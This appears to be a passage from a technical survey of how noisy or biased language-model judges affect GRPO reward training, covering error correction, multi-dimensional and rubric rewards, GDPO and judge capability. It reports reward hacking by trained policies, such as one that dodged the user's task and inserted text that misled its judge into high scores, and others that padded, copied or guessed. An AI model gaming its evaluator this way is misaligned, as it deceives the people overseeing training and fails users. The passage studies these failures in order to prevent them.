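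The formula El Mansouri and colleagues use is a backward correction, which estimates the true verdict from the observed one. A forward correction instead weights the updates so that their average direction is right. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) describes one by Cai and colleagues that needs only the false-negative rate. This is possible because, if a pass has weight n and a fail has weight n − 1, correct responses average 0 and wrong ones average −J, whatever p is. But the two weights differ by 1, like the original verdicts, so subtracting the group's mean would restore the uncorrected advantages.

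None of these tests used a prompted language-model judge. Correcting a judge that gives scores from 1 to 10 would also be more complicated, because it would require the probability of each score at each level of true quality.

### When the errors are not independent

A single pair of error rates can hide large differences between prompts. Suppose a judge is always right on half of the prompts and guesses at random on the other half. The average error rates p and n are both 0.25 and J is 0.5, so the correction doubles every advantage. Updates become twice the proper size on the prompts the judge scores correctly, and the noise doubles on the prompts where it guesses.

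Xin's measurements suggest that real errors cluster in this way. They cover 24,998 groups of eight answers by Qwen2.5-1.5B to mathematics problems, scored by rule-based checkers. The correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group, mentioned earlier, varied greatly with the form of the answer. It was about zero for answers with written units, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. For m scores with correlation ρ, the number of independent scores that would carry as much information is

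m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

By this measure, a group of eight answers is equivalent to 1.7 independent ones. In a partial run with a 7-billion-parameter policy, the correlation rose to 0.66 and the equivalent number fell to 1.4. Whatever causes the clustering, the remedy would be to estimate separate error rates for different kinds of prompts, which requires many more labelled examples.

Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are a more serious problem for this method. If a judge passes wrong answers because they contain a stock phrase, multiplying the advantages by 1/J also multiplies the reward for using that phrase. Egashira and colleagues found the damage from such errors hard to predict from the overall error rate or from J, so a developer could estimate p and n accurately and still fail to predict a collapse.

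## Do rewards with several dimensions tolerate a biased rater?

A developer can have the judge score a response separately on, say, accuracy, completeness, safety, clarity and tone, and use the average as the reward instead of a single overall score. One argument for this design is that the other four scores outweigh a bias in one. Averaging does dilute such a bias, but how much it helps depends on how the dimensions vary together, and it doesn't dilute a bias that affects all of them.

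### How much does averaging help?

Suppose the reward is the average of K equally weighted dimensions, and the judge adds b points to one of them whenever a response has some irrelevant feature. The reward for those responses rises by b/K. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, so the spread of the average matters too. If true quality on each dimension has a standard deviation of s within the group, and each pair of dimensions has a correlation of ρ, the average has a standard deviation of

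s · √((1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K).

Dividing b/K by this number gives the bias in standard deviations of the reward. In a reward based on one dimension alone, the bias would be b/s. Averaging therefore makes the bias smaller by a factor of

√(K · (1 + (K − 1)ρ)).

The factor is K if the dimensions rise and fall together (ρ = 1), but only √K if they are independent (ρ = 0). It is smaller for independent dimensions because averaging also shrinks the real differences between responses, and GRPO's division then enlarges whatever remains.

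The table gives the results for five dimensions, with s and b both equal to one point. These results are original calculations from GRPO's formula, not published or measured values.

| Correlation between dimensions | Standard deviation of the reward | Bias in one dimension, in standard deviations | Protection factor | Same bias in all five dimensions, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
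| −0.2 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 5.00 |
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 2.2 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 3.9 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

When the judge makes the same error on every dimension, the average rises by b instead of b/K. If the dimensions are independent, the bias is then more than twice as large relative to the reward's spread as it would be in a single dimension. For example, a judge that favors long answers may well give them extra credit for accuracy, completeness and clarity at once.

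Using several dimensions also stops protecting against rater bias when the dimensions conflict, as thoroughness and brevity often do. Real differences between responses then cancel in the average, but the bias remains.

A developer can't take ρ directly from the judge's scores. If the judge's general impression of a response raises or lowers all five scores, those scores will correlate strongly even if the true qualities are unrelated. The calculation also leaves out random noise and the spread that the bias adds to the rewards.

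Under a rule that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, averaging K dimensions weakens a bias in one of them by the full factor of K relative to the KL penalty, however correlated the dimensions are. In the earlier example with a β of 0.02, a bonus of 0.05 raised a neutral feature from 5% of responses to 39%. If the bonus affects only one of five averaged dimensions, it adds 0.01 to the reward, and the feature rises only to 8%. Summing the five scores without changing β leaves the bonus at 0.05.

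Averaging also limits the effect of a biased score. If the reward is the average of five dimensions, each scored from 0 to 1, an error in one dimension can change it by at most 0.2. That is less than the smallest bonus tested in CHERRL (0.3), so the hacking in those runs doesn't rule out tolerance to a bias in one dimension.

### Errors in some criteria but not others

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, measured how far errors in part of a rubric change the policy update. They took stored responses with GPT-5.5's yes-or-no verdicts on each criterion, flipped some verdicts at random in a fixed 30% of the criteria, and recalculated the GRPO advantages. The table shows how similar the new advantages are to the original ones, where 100% means the same direction and 0% means no relation. It compares the plain reward, which is the share of criteria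 met, with the paper's own method.

| Dataset | Plain reward, corruption level 0.10 | Plain reward, level 0.20 | Item-response reward, level 0.10 | Item-response reward, level 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 68.9% | 49.7% | 72.1% | 55.7% |
| Science | 62.2% | 43.4% | 66.5% | 50.4% |
| RaR-Science | 51.5% | 35.3% | 54.3% | 39.5% |
| RubricBench | 61.0% | 36.1% | 63.0% | 39.1% |

The other 70% of the criteria were untouched, yet at a level of 0.20 the plain reward's similarity fell to 50% or less on every dataset. One likely reason is that few criteria distinguish the responses to a given prompt. Depending on the dataset and policy, between 52% and 81% of criteria received the same verdict for every response in the group. These criteria have no effect on GRPO unless an error makes their verdicts differ. A ten-criterion rubric may therefore have only three or four criteria that separate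 the responses, in which case it protects against errors about as well as a much shorter rubric.

The item-response reward borrows from the statistics of school tests, where questions differ in difficulty and in how well they separate strong students from weak ones. Each criterion j has a difficulty d_j and a discrimination a_j, and a response of quality z passes it with probability

Φ(a_j · (z − d_j)),

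where Φ is the bell-curve function from the discussion of pass rates. The reward is the value of z that best explains the response's whole pattern of verdicts, given a mild assumption that extreme values are rare.

If the verdicts on one criterion are only weakly related to those on the others, its fitted discrimination is low and it counts for less. For example, a variant with a logistic curve ranks responses by adding up the discriminations of the criteria they pass. Suppose four criteria have a discrimination of 1 and a faulty one has 0.2. A response that passes three good criteria gets 3, and one that passes two good criteria and the faulty one gets 2.2, whereas counting passes would tie them.

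The method helped when errors fell on particular criteria, including criteria selected only for their vague or lengthy wording. When the judge was instead lenient towards longer responses, it did worse than the plain reward in all 19 combinations of dataset, policy and group size, by 1.2 percentage points on average. Leniency of this kind raises verdicts on many criteria together, and the model treats agreement between criteria as evidence of quality. It therefore offers no defence against a shared bias, which is probably the more common kind in a single judge. (The comparison slightly favours the plain reward, because the original advantages came from that reward.)

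Yazdani and colleagues trained policies on GPT-5.5's ordinary verdicts, not on the corrupted ones. A Qwen3.5-4B policy trained with the item-response reward met a share of criteria 1.7 percentage points higher than one trained with the usual weighted points. The difference was −0.2 percentage points for Qwen3.5-2B and +0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, with one training run per condition.

The judge's natural randomness was much milder than the injected errors, with repeated verdicts agreeing about 95% of the time. But a few changed verdicts are enough to reorder similar responses. From one set of verdicts to the next, only 71% of the response pairs that the weighted points separated kept their order, compared with 73% for the item-response reward.

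### Training with several attributes

The best evidence that several dimensions reduce reward hacking comes from trained reward models. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, argue that a reward covering attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity forces a policy to balance them, so it can't reach the top score by improving only one. (With an average, it can still gain by improving only one. Five extra points in one of five dimensions are worth as much as one extra point in each.)

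They trained a 2-billion-parameter policy with PPO on prompts unlike those used to train the reward model, and measured true quality with a larger reward model trained on human preferences. True quality rose steadily when they combined an ordinary reward model with a separate multi-attribute one, but fell when they used a method that separated only length from quality.

A second test used the reward models to pick the best of up to 405 responses, without training the policy. In this test, the same combination did worse than the ordinary reward model alone, because the multi-attribute model had less training data and scored less accurately. An extra dimension can therefore increase the reward's overall error, even though it dilutes the error from the other dimensions.

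Zhang and colleagues then trained one network to predict both kinds of score. This worked best in both tests, but it did about as well when they used only the overall score as the reward. Since that reward is a single number, dilution can't explain the improvement. Learning to predict the attributes seems to have improved the network's internal representation of quality. A prompted judge that reports five scores gets no such training. The experiments also didn't add a bias to one attribute, so they test general resistance to hacking rather than tolerance of a particular biased rater.

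Checklist rewards use many narrow questions in place of a few broad attributes. As Yazdani and colleagues describe it, the method of Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) builds a checklist for each prompt from the ways sample responses fail. It then uses generated importance weights to combine a judge's scores with the results of small checking programs. The programs may do more to reduce bias than the number of items does. A judge's bias toward a confident tone may affect its answers to all twenty questions on a checklist, but it won't affect a program that counts words. A gain in overall quality from checklists would not establish that the programs help more, because better coverage of the task could also produce it.

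*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (V and Gandhudi, 2026) tests faulty rewards more directly by retraining a policy under each of seven imperfect checkers, one of them a language-model judge. The task is to make decisions about access permissions, where a program can list every minimal set of reasons that justifies a decision. One checker tested only whether the cited reasons were sufficient, so it in effect lacked a dimension, a deduction for unnecessary reasons. The policy learned to pad its answers with extra reasons. Its reward ended at 0.940, while the true faithfulness of its reasons fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The test covered 96 cases, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

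Rubrics can have the same weakness even when the judge applies them correctly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of hacking. In the first, the judge marks criteria as met when stronger judges do not. In the second, strong judges using the rubric prefer responses that judges without the rubric consider worse overall. Averaging more criteria could reduce the first problem, but it would help with the second only if the new criteria covered what the rubric had missed.

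### The easiest dimension can win

A bias in one dimension gives the policy an easy way to earn reward. An accurate dimension can have a similar effect if it is easy to satisfy. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) found this in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, using Qwen and Llama models of 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. In one setting, they gave one point for correct mathematics and another for answers under 200 tokens. When they summed the two rewards, a Qwen3-1.7B policy learned to skip the working and give a short, wrong answer.

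Li and colleagues model this failure with two strategies. Suppose the first always gives a short answer and is correct 10% of the time, while the second is correct 91% of the time but short only 10%. Their average rewards are 1.10 and 1.01, so training favours the short guesses. Li and colleagues prove that in this model GRPO's average update eventually leads to the first strategy from any starting point. In their experiments, lowering the weight on brevity delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another.

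The dilution arithmetic suggests this would not happen if brevity were one of five dimensions and the other four all depended on a correct answer. The guesses would then earn 1.4 and the careful answers 3.74. The protection comes from having several dimensions that rise and fall together, so adding more easy ones, such as politeness or tidy formatting, would weaken it.

Li and colleagues solve the problem by giving credit for brevity only when the answer is correct. The guesses then earn 0.2 and the careful answers still earn 1.01. With this rule, Qwen3-4B solved 58.1% of problems within four attempts, compared with 22.0% when the rewards were added together, and its responses were 44% shorter than with a reward for correctness alone. If the same rule were applied to a judge's scores, a bias about style would affect only responses that the judge scores as accurate. A bias in the accuracy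 score would become more serious, because that score would also determine whether a response could earn the other rewards.

Developers sometimes add a dimension specifically to cancel a known bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) shows that this can have harmful side effects. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts, using a trained reward model's score minus a length penalty as the reward. They ran four seeds at each of three penalty strengths, including zero. The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training.

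Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence, another feature that the reward model favours. A simpler mechanism may also contribute, because a very short answer has less room for qualifications or for working out the facts. Either way, one fault replaced another, and a developer who tracked only length would have considered the correction a success.

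They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere, even if the true quality of those responses is known. Their standard correction removes the reward's dependence on length in that set and leaves its measured dependence on confidence unchanged. The shifted bias appears only in the new responses that the policy learns to write. They reviewed 30 published bias corrections and found none reported with the evidence needed to rule out such a shift. They recommend starting from at least two different models, using the corrected reward to select responses or to train, and measuring length, confidence, agreement with the user and correctness in the resulting responses.

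This evidence comes from a trained reward model, not a prompted judge. The proof covers both because it applies to any numerical reward that meets mild mathematical conditions, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) studied systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Policies trained on several quick-to-compute measures of word use, as substitutes for a judge's criteria, learned to copy passages from the documents. On medical research questions from PubMedQA, these policies stated the right answer themselves 21% of the time on average, compared with 51% for the untrained models. Across twelve retrained policies, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (correlation of −0.74). Copying recurred under every tested weighting that gave credit for overlap with the documents.

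Having several measures did not help here, probably because copying raised more than one of them. An added safeguard, a format penalty that levelled off at a maximum, increased copying. In a comparison with six seeds, policies trained with the penalty copied at a rate of 0.99, compared with 0.27 when Nagori used only a text-cleaning step. The training rewards were simple formulas, so the study shows that combined proxies can share a weakness but doesn't measure how often a language-model judge's dimensions do.

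### Leniency when the judge checks many rules at once

To save money, a developer may ask the judge to check every dimension in one call. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues found in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* that this changes the verdicts. In one example, an AI response told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when asked only about the rule against regulated advice, but found none when it checked the response against 57 rules, including that one.

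Almost all such contradictions were in the lenient direction, and in every model tested they became more common as the number of rules grew. Training the judge for consistency and writing clearer rules helped, but asking the judge to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help.

GRPO would cancel this leniency only if it raised the score of every response to a prompt equally, but overlooking a violation raises only the score of a response that contains one. If four of eight responses contain bad advice and the judge misses it, they tie with the other four, and the policy no longer learns to avoid it. Adding rules can therefore dilute a bias in any single rule but also make the judge miss more violations. Judging each rule separately avoids this but requires a call for each rule. Yazdani and colleagues reduced the number of calls by choosing the most informative criteria for each group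 of responses. With about half as many judge requests, their policies met nearly the same share of criteria as policies trained using ordinary GRPO with full judging.

Liao and colleagues examined verdicts on fixed responses and did not train policies on those verdicts. The effect on training is an inference, though it agrees with the earlier experiment, in which most judges were less accurate when they scored all criteria in a single call.

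### Standardising each dimension separately

So far, the reward has been an average or sum that GRPO standardises afterwards. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose standardising each dimension first. For response i and dimension k, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization computes

A_i^(k) = (r_i^(k) − mean(r^(k))) / std(r^(k)),

using only the scores on that dimension within the group. It then adds the K results, with weights if the developer wants them, and rescales the totals across the whole batch.

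GDPO is meant to preserve distinctions that GRPO loses. Suppose two responses are scored with two pass/fail rewards. If one response fails both and the other passes one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 (using the sample standard deviation). If the better response passes both, GRPO gives the same advantages, whereas GDPO gives −1.41 and +1.41.

GDPO did better than GRPO in tests on tool use, mathematics and programming. On a mathematics competition, it raised accuracy by up to 6.3% for one model and 2.3% for another while keeping more responses short. In the tool-use task, programs computed both rewards by checking the format and comparing the output with known answers. Such rewards have little random noise, so a small difference in reward between responses is usually real.

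A judge's scores, however, can vary by chance even when responses are equally good. Suppose eight responses differ widely in accuracy but are equally clear, and the judge happens to give one of the least accurate a 9 for clarity instead of an 8. The table compares the two methods in this case. It leaves out GDPO's final rescaling, which would change the numbers by less than 1% if every group in the batch looked like this one.

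| Responses | Accuracy | Clarity | GRPO on the sum | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | −1.02 | +1.30 |
| 1 | 3 | 8 | −1.50 | −1.72 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | −0.54 | −0.83 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | +0.42 | +0.07 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | +1.38 | +0.96 |

Under GRPO, a mostly wrong response gains little from the clarity point it received by chance. GDPO gives the same response the highest advantage in the group because it scales the one-point difference in clarity up to match the six-point range in accuracy. *RAGEN-2* proves the same amplification for a single reward, and GDPO applies it to each dimension separately.

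The same calculation changes the protection against bias. If the judge adds 0.1 points for clarity to responses with bullet points and otherwise scores clarity equally, averaging the dimensions makes the bonus negligible next to real differences in accuracy. GDPO gives those responses the same advantages whether the bonus is 0.1 or 5, so it magnifies small biases and the factor of b/K no longer applies. GDPO can also help, because it limits the influence of a biased dimension whose scores vary much more than the others.

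The small constant that programs add to the standard deviation works when all scores in a dimension are identical, but it is far too small to offset a one-point difference like the one in clarity. Some descriptions of GDPO still suggest that nearly constant dimensions need no special handling, and *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points to this constant as the reason.

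Similarly, *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses GDPO to train a judge, states that a dimension stops contributing once the model has mastered it. This is true of any group in which every response gets the same score. A judge that misreads 5% of responses at random would still create score differences in 34% of groups of eight, and in those groups the error would receive full weight.

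Qian and colleagues also adjust the weights during training. They give each dimension a target and increase its weight while the average reward is below the target. If a judge supplied the rewards, this adjustment would bring back a kind of bias that GRPO normally removes. If the judge marked every response too low for tone, tone would appear to be below its target, and the program would keep increasing its weight up to a preset limit.

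Correcting for correlations between dimensions doesn't solve the problem of noisy dimensions either. *CorrGRPO* (2026) uses these correlations to rescale the combined advantages, but its version for GDPO multiplies every advantage in a batch by the same number, so the noisy dimension keeps the same share of the update. Dividing each dimension's scores by their typical standard deviation over many prompts would be more promising. It would put accuracy and clarity on comparable scales, and when the responses in a group are equally clear, it wouldn't magnify a chance one-point difference in their clarity scores.

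## Does a more capable judge give a more reliable reward?

A stronger judge usually credits fewer bad answers, but a policy can still find the judge's remaining errors during training. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this on grade-school mathematics, where an answer key shows which answers the judge wrongly credited. The policies had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The judges read each solution without the key, and the reward was computed from the probabilities they gave to "Yes" and "No".

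Before training, Wang set each judge's pass mark so that it accepted 80% of correct answers. If FPR₀ is the share of wrong answers it accepted at that point and FPR the share it accepted later, the "fooled fraction" is

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀).

At first, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers. After 100 to 150 steps it accepted 47%, so h was 0.31/0.84, or 0.37. The table gives h for the smaller policy over the same steps.

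| Judge family | 1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 to 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 | – | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.99 | – | 0.85 |

Within each model family, the larger judge was fooled less during training. Size is a poor guide across families, though. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge did slightly worse than a Qwen judge less than half its size. A judge's ability to separate right from wrong answers before training was a better guide, and it correlated with h at −0.69 across twelve judge-policy pairs.

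Wang compared a 3-billion-parameter judge training the smaller policy with a 7-billion-parameter judge training the larger one. The policy in the first pairing reached an h of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner, even though the gap between judge and policy was wider. This result runs against some researchers' expectation that the gap matters more than the judge itself. However, twelve pairings are too few to settle the question, and only one had a judge smaller than its policy.

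Even with the best judge, Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on new problems only stayed flat. With the smallest OLMo judge, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. Rewards from the answer key raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points but didn't clearly help the smaller one.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Wang's judges answered without reasoning first. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, researchers at Meta and Yale tested whether reasoning makes a judge harder to exploit. They used scores from a reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, as a proxy for true quality. They trained smaller judges, all built on Qwen3 models, on roughly 164,000 examples that the reference judge had scored from 0 to 9.

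The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

1 − (predicted score − reference score)² / 81,

so a miss of three points earned 0.89. This second stage mainly taught them to return well-formed output.

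The researchers used these judges to train Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B policies for up to 1,200 steps. Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually received a 9 from their own judge, but their scores from the reference judge rose and then fell. A larger judge delayed the fall and raised the peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the fall, and neither did a KL penalty at any of the four strengths tested.

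Under the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference judge's scores kept rising, slowly until about step 700 to 1,000 and then much faster. (With the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge they eventually fell, though from a higher peak than with its non-reasoning counterpart.)

The late jump came from misleading the judge rather than from better outputs. In the 100 outputs the researchers read from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policy consistently avoided the user's task and added text that led the judge to treat this as the right response. The reference judge gave such outputs high scores even after the researchers added a warning about the pattern to its instructions.

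On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares answers with a baseline model's, the same policy scored 89.6%, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's o3. It scored 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86.2% on them by similar means. The Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 policies did not do as well on Arena-Hard, so finding such a strategy may depend on the starting model.

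### Agreement does not predict the outcome

A developer choosing among these judges would probably check how well each agreed with the reference judge on a fixed set of responses. The table shows that agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect) beside the training results.

| Judge | Agreement | Reference judge's scores for the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
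| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics by the reference judge | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned from scores alone | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The judge with the highest agreement still led to reward hacking. Two others had nearly the same agreement, about 86, but opposite results. An 8-billion-parameter judge that learned by copying very short reasoning, 43 tokens on average, led to worse hacking than one that copied reasoning of about 200 tokens.

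One plausible explanation is that the small judges learned the reference judge's blind spots along with its reasoning, so a policy that learned to mislead one could also mislead the other. But this can't explain everything, because the policy's outputs also misled GPT-4.1, which had no part in training these judges. The experiment therefore shows that reasoning changes which evaluators a policy can fool, but not that reasoning judges train better policies.

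Large differences in accuracy can still matter. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

### A weak and a strong judge with the same rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues compared two judges that far apart, using rubrics instead of overall scores. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical prompts, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with gpt-oss-120b, and did the same with science prompts. A panel of three more advanced models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the judges' verdicts but did not influence training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria, and gpt-oss-120b on 92.1%.

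Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that the judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. They then calculated

wrongly credited share = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits.

On medical prompts, this share rose from 39% to 65% under the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, as mentioned earlier. Under the strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. The science results were similar, as the share rose from 63% to 75% under the weak judge and ranged from 19% to 28% under the strong one.

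The weak judge may not have made more mistakes per step, because the share of false credits can also rise when real improvements become rarer. For example, four false credits are 40% of ten credits but 67% of six. Either way, most of the new reward late in training was undeserved. The share rose about as much for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters under GPT-4o-mini, so a stronger policy did not prevent the problem.

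HealthBench scores, which GPT-4.1 assigned, also diverged.

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 50 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The policy trained with the weak judge lost about a fifth of its gain after step 200. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each condition only once, but the same divergence appeared in both subjects, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

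### An accurate judge with a poor rubric

A better judge corrects the verdicts on a rubric's criteria, but it can't change their weights or add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three panel models to compare the medical policy trained under the strong judge with the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the panel rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower overall.

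The rubrics help explain this result. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Less than 9% went to criteria covering errors and other things to avoid. During training, the share of the first kind that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success on the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers contain more claims, and the number of incorrect claims rose too.

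In the comparison without rubrics, the models had instructions to watch for padding and to rank a short, accurate answer above a long one with several errors. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it probably enlarged the margin. No doctors took part in the comparison. The strong judge still helped, since the overall rating fell more than twice as far under the weak one.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also tests where the fault lies. After ordinary rubric training, a policy met more of its training criteria, but its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's, according to separate criteria from physicians. The researchers then kept the wording of the training criteria but gave credit for a group of them only if the answer met them all, so that meeting easy criteria could no longer make up for missing an emergency instruction. This change recovered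 a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers recovered almost none.

### Why three judges trained similar policies

In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems to conflict with this. They trained Qwen2.5-32B separately with three judges, keeping the prompts and rubrics the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 evaluated the policies on Arena-Hard and on PLawBench, a test of Chinese legal reasoning.

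| Training judge | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

No two judges differ by more than two points on any test. Zhang and colleagues conclude that applying a rubric reliably matters more than general capability. They designed their rubrics to be easy to apply reliably. For example, a criterion might require the answer to explain that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding, which a judge can check by reading, whereas checking for a "scientifically accurate explanation" would require scientific knowledge beyond the rubric. They also rewrote vague questions as specific scenarios, and kept only those on which the untrained policy met 20% to 50% of the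 criteria.

Better rubrics may explain part of the difference from the medical experiment, but probably not all of it. Nearly half of the weight in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics also went to specific assertions that an answer had to contain, but GPT-4o-mini still gave undeserved credit.

The experiments also differ in their choice of judges. On 100 verdicts checked by people, Qwen3-235B was right 83% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 81%. Qwen3-235B was mostly too lenient, wrongly passing 16 criteria and wrongly failing one, while Sonnet 4.6 was mostly too strict, wrongly passing one and wrongly failing 18. Zhang and colleagues did not check Qwen3-32B this way, so the experiment may not include a weak judge. In the RaRE experiments described earlier, switching among five single judges changed the HealthBench score by up to 0.043.

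The length of training may matter most. The QUBRIC policies trained for 60 steps. In the medical experiment, the policies trained under the weak and strong judges had the same HealthBench score at step 50 and differed only later. The steps in the two experiments seem similar in size, at about 130 prompts each. Policy size is a less likely explanation, because Mahmoud and colleagues also saw the wrongly credited share rise in a 32-billion-parameter policy.

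The two evaluations also measure different things. Mahmoud and colleagues checked whether each new credit was deserved, while QUBRIC's comparison of judges relies on benchmark scores from a single model. That model had also judged one of the policies during training. It did not favour that policy, which is mildly reassuring, but such scores can rise for reasons other than quality, as the Llama policy's 89.6% on creative writing shows.

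### When the evaluator shares the judge's errors

Suppose training lowers an answer's true quality by one point and adds text that earns four undeserved points from the training judge. If the evaluator gives that text half as many undeserved points, its score for the answer still rises by one point (−1 + 2). The evaluator's score falls only if it gives the added text less than one undeserved point.

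Evaluators often resemble the training judge. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, gpt-oss-20b was one of the two training judges, and gpt-oss-120b, from the same family, graded all the policies. If both models tend to score the same kinds of answers highly, the policies trained with gpt-oss-20b could get higher grades even if their answers were no better.

Choosing an evaluator from another company only partly reduces this risk, because models from different families share some errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had also labelled. All nine models gave the same label to 319 pairs, and 29 of those labels differed from the human majority's. If the models had made their errors independently, all nine would almost never have agreed on a wrong label. *Agreement Overstates Evidence*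 (2026) found somewhat more independence, with ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones, but using a different model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors.

These studies used fixed items, but training also pushes the model to find the judge's errors, some of which other judges share. When Wang showed Llama-3.2-3B the wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges with 3 and 7 billion parameters, between 7% and 36% of them fooled it too. Answers that had fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge rarely fooled it. This suggests that the errors a better judge still makes are more likely to be shared by other judges, though Wang tested only one other judge.

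The same problem affects the panel in the medical experiment. Mahmoud and colleagues counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel models rejected it, so any mistake that even one of them shared with the training judge passed as a real gain. The strong judge's 15% to 21% is therefore a lower bound, and it may be further below the true figure than the weak judge's figures are if strong models make similar mistakes. There is some sign of this, since GPT-4o-mini and gpt-oss-120b made the same kinds of error, such as accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, in nearly the same proportions, although GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits.

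Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a check that needs no second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the policy without the rubric. With the weak judge, this difference stopped shrinking at about the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward was still rising. The check can show when a policy has stopped learning to meet the rubric's criteria, but it can't detect whether those criteria are wrong.

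Checking answers against an answer key, where one exists, avoids the problem of shared errors. When Wang trained the smaller policy with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the share of answers to new problems that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while accuracy measured against the key fell from 33% to 25%.

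## Do demonstrations, reference answers and checkable rewards protect against a biased rater?

People who say that strong supervision makes a biased judge tolerable may mean any of several practices. One is supervised fine-tuning, in which the policy learns to reproduce good example answers, called demonstrations, before or during reinforcement learning. Another is giving an expert's reference answer to the judge or to the model that writes the rubric. A third is combining the judge's score with a reward that a program computes, for example by checking whether the final answer is correct.

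Demonstrations change what the policy tends to write, and a reference answer leaves less to the judge's discretion. A checkable reward adds a term to the reward that the judge's bias cannot affect.

### Demonstrations as a starting point and an anchor

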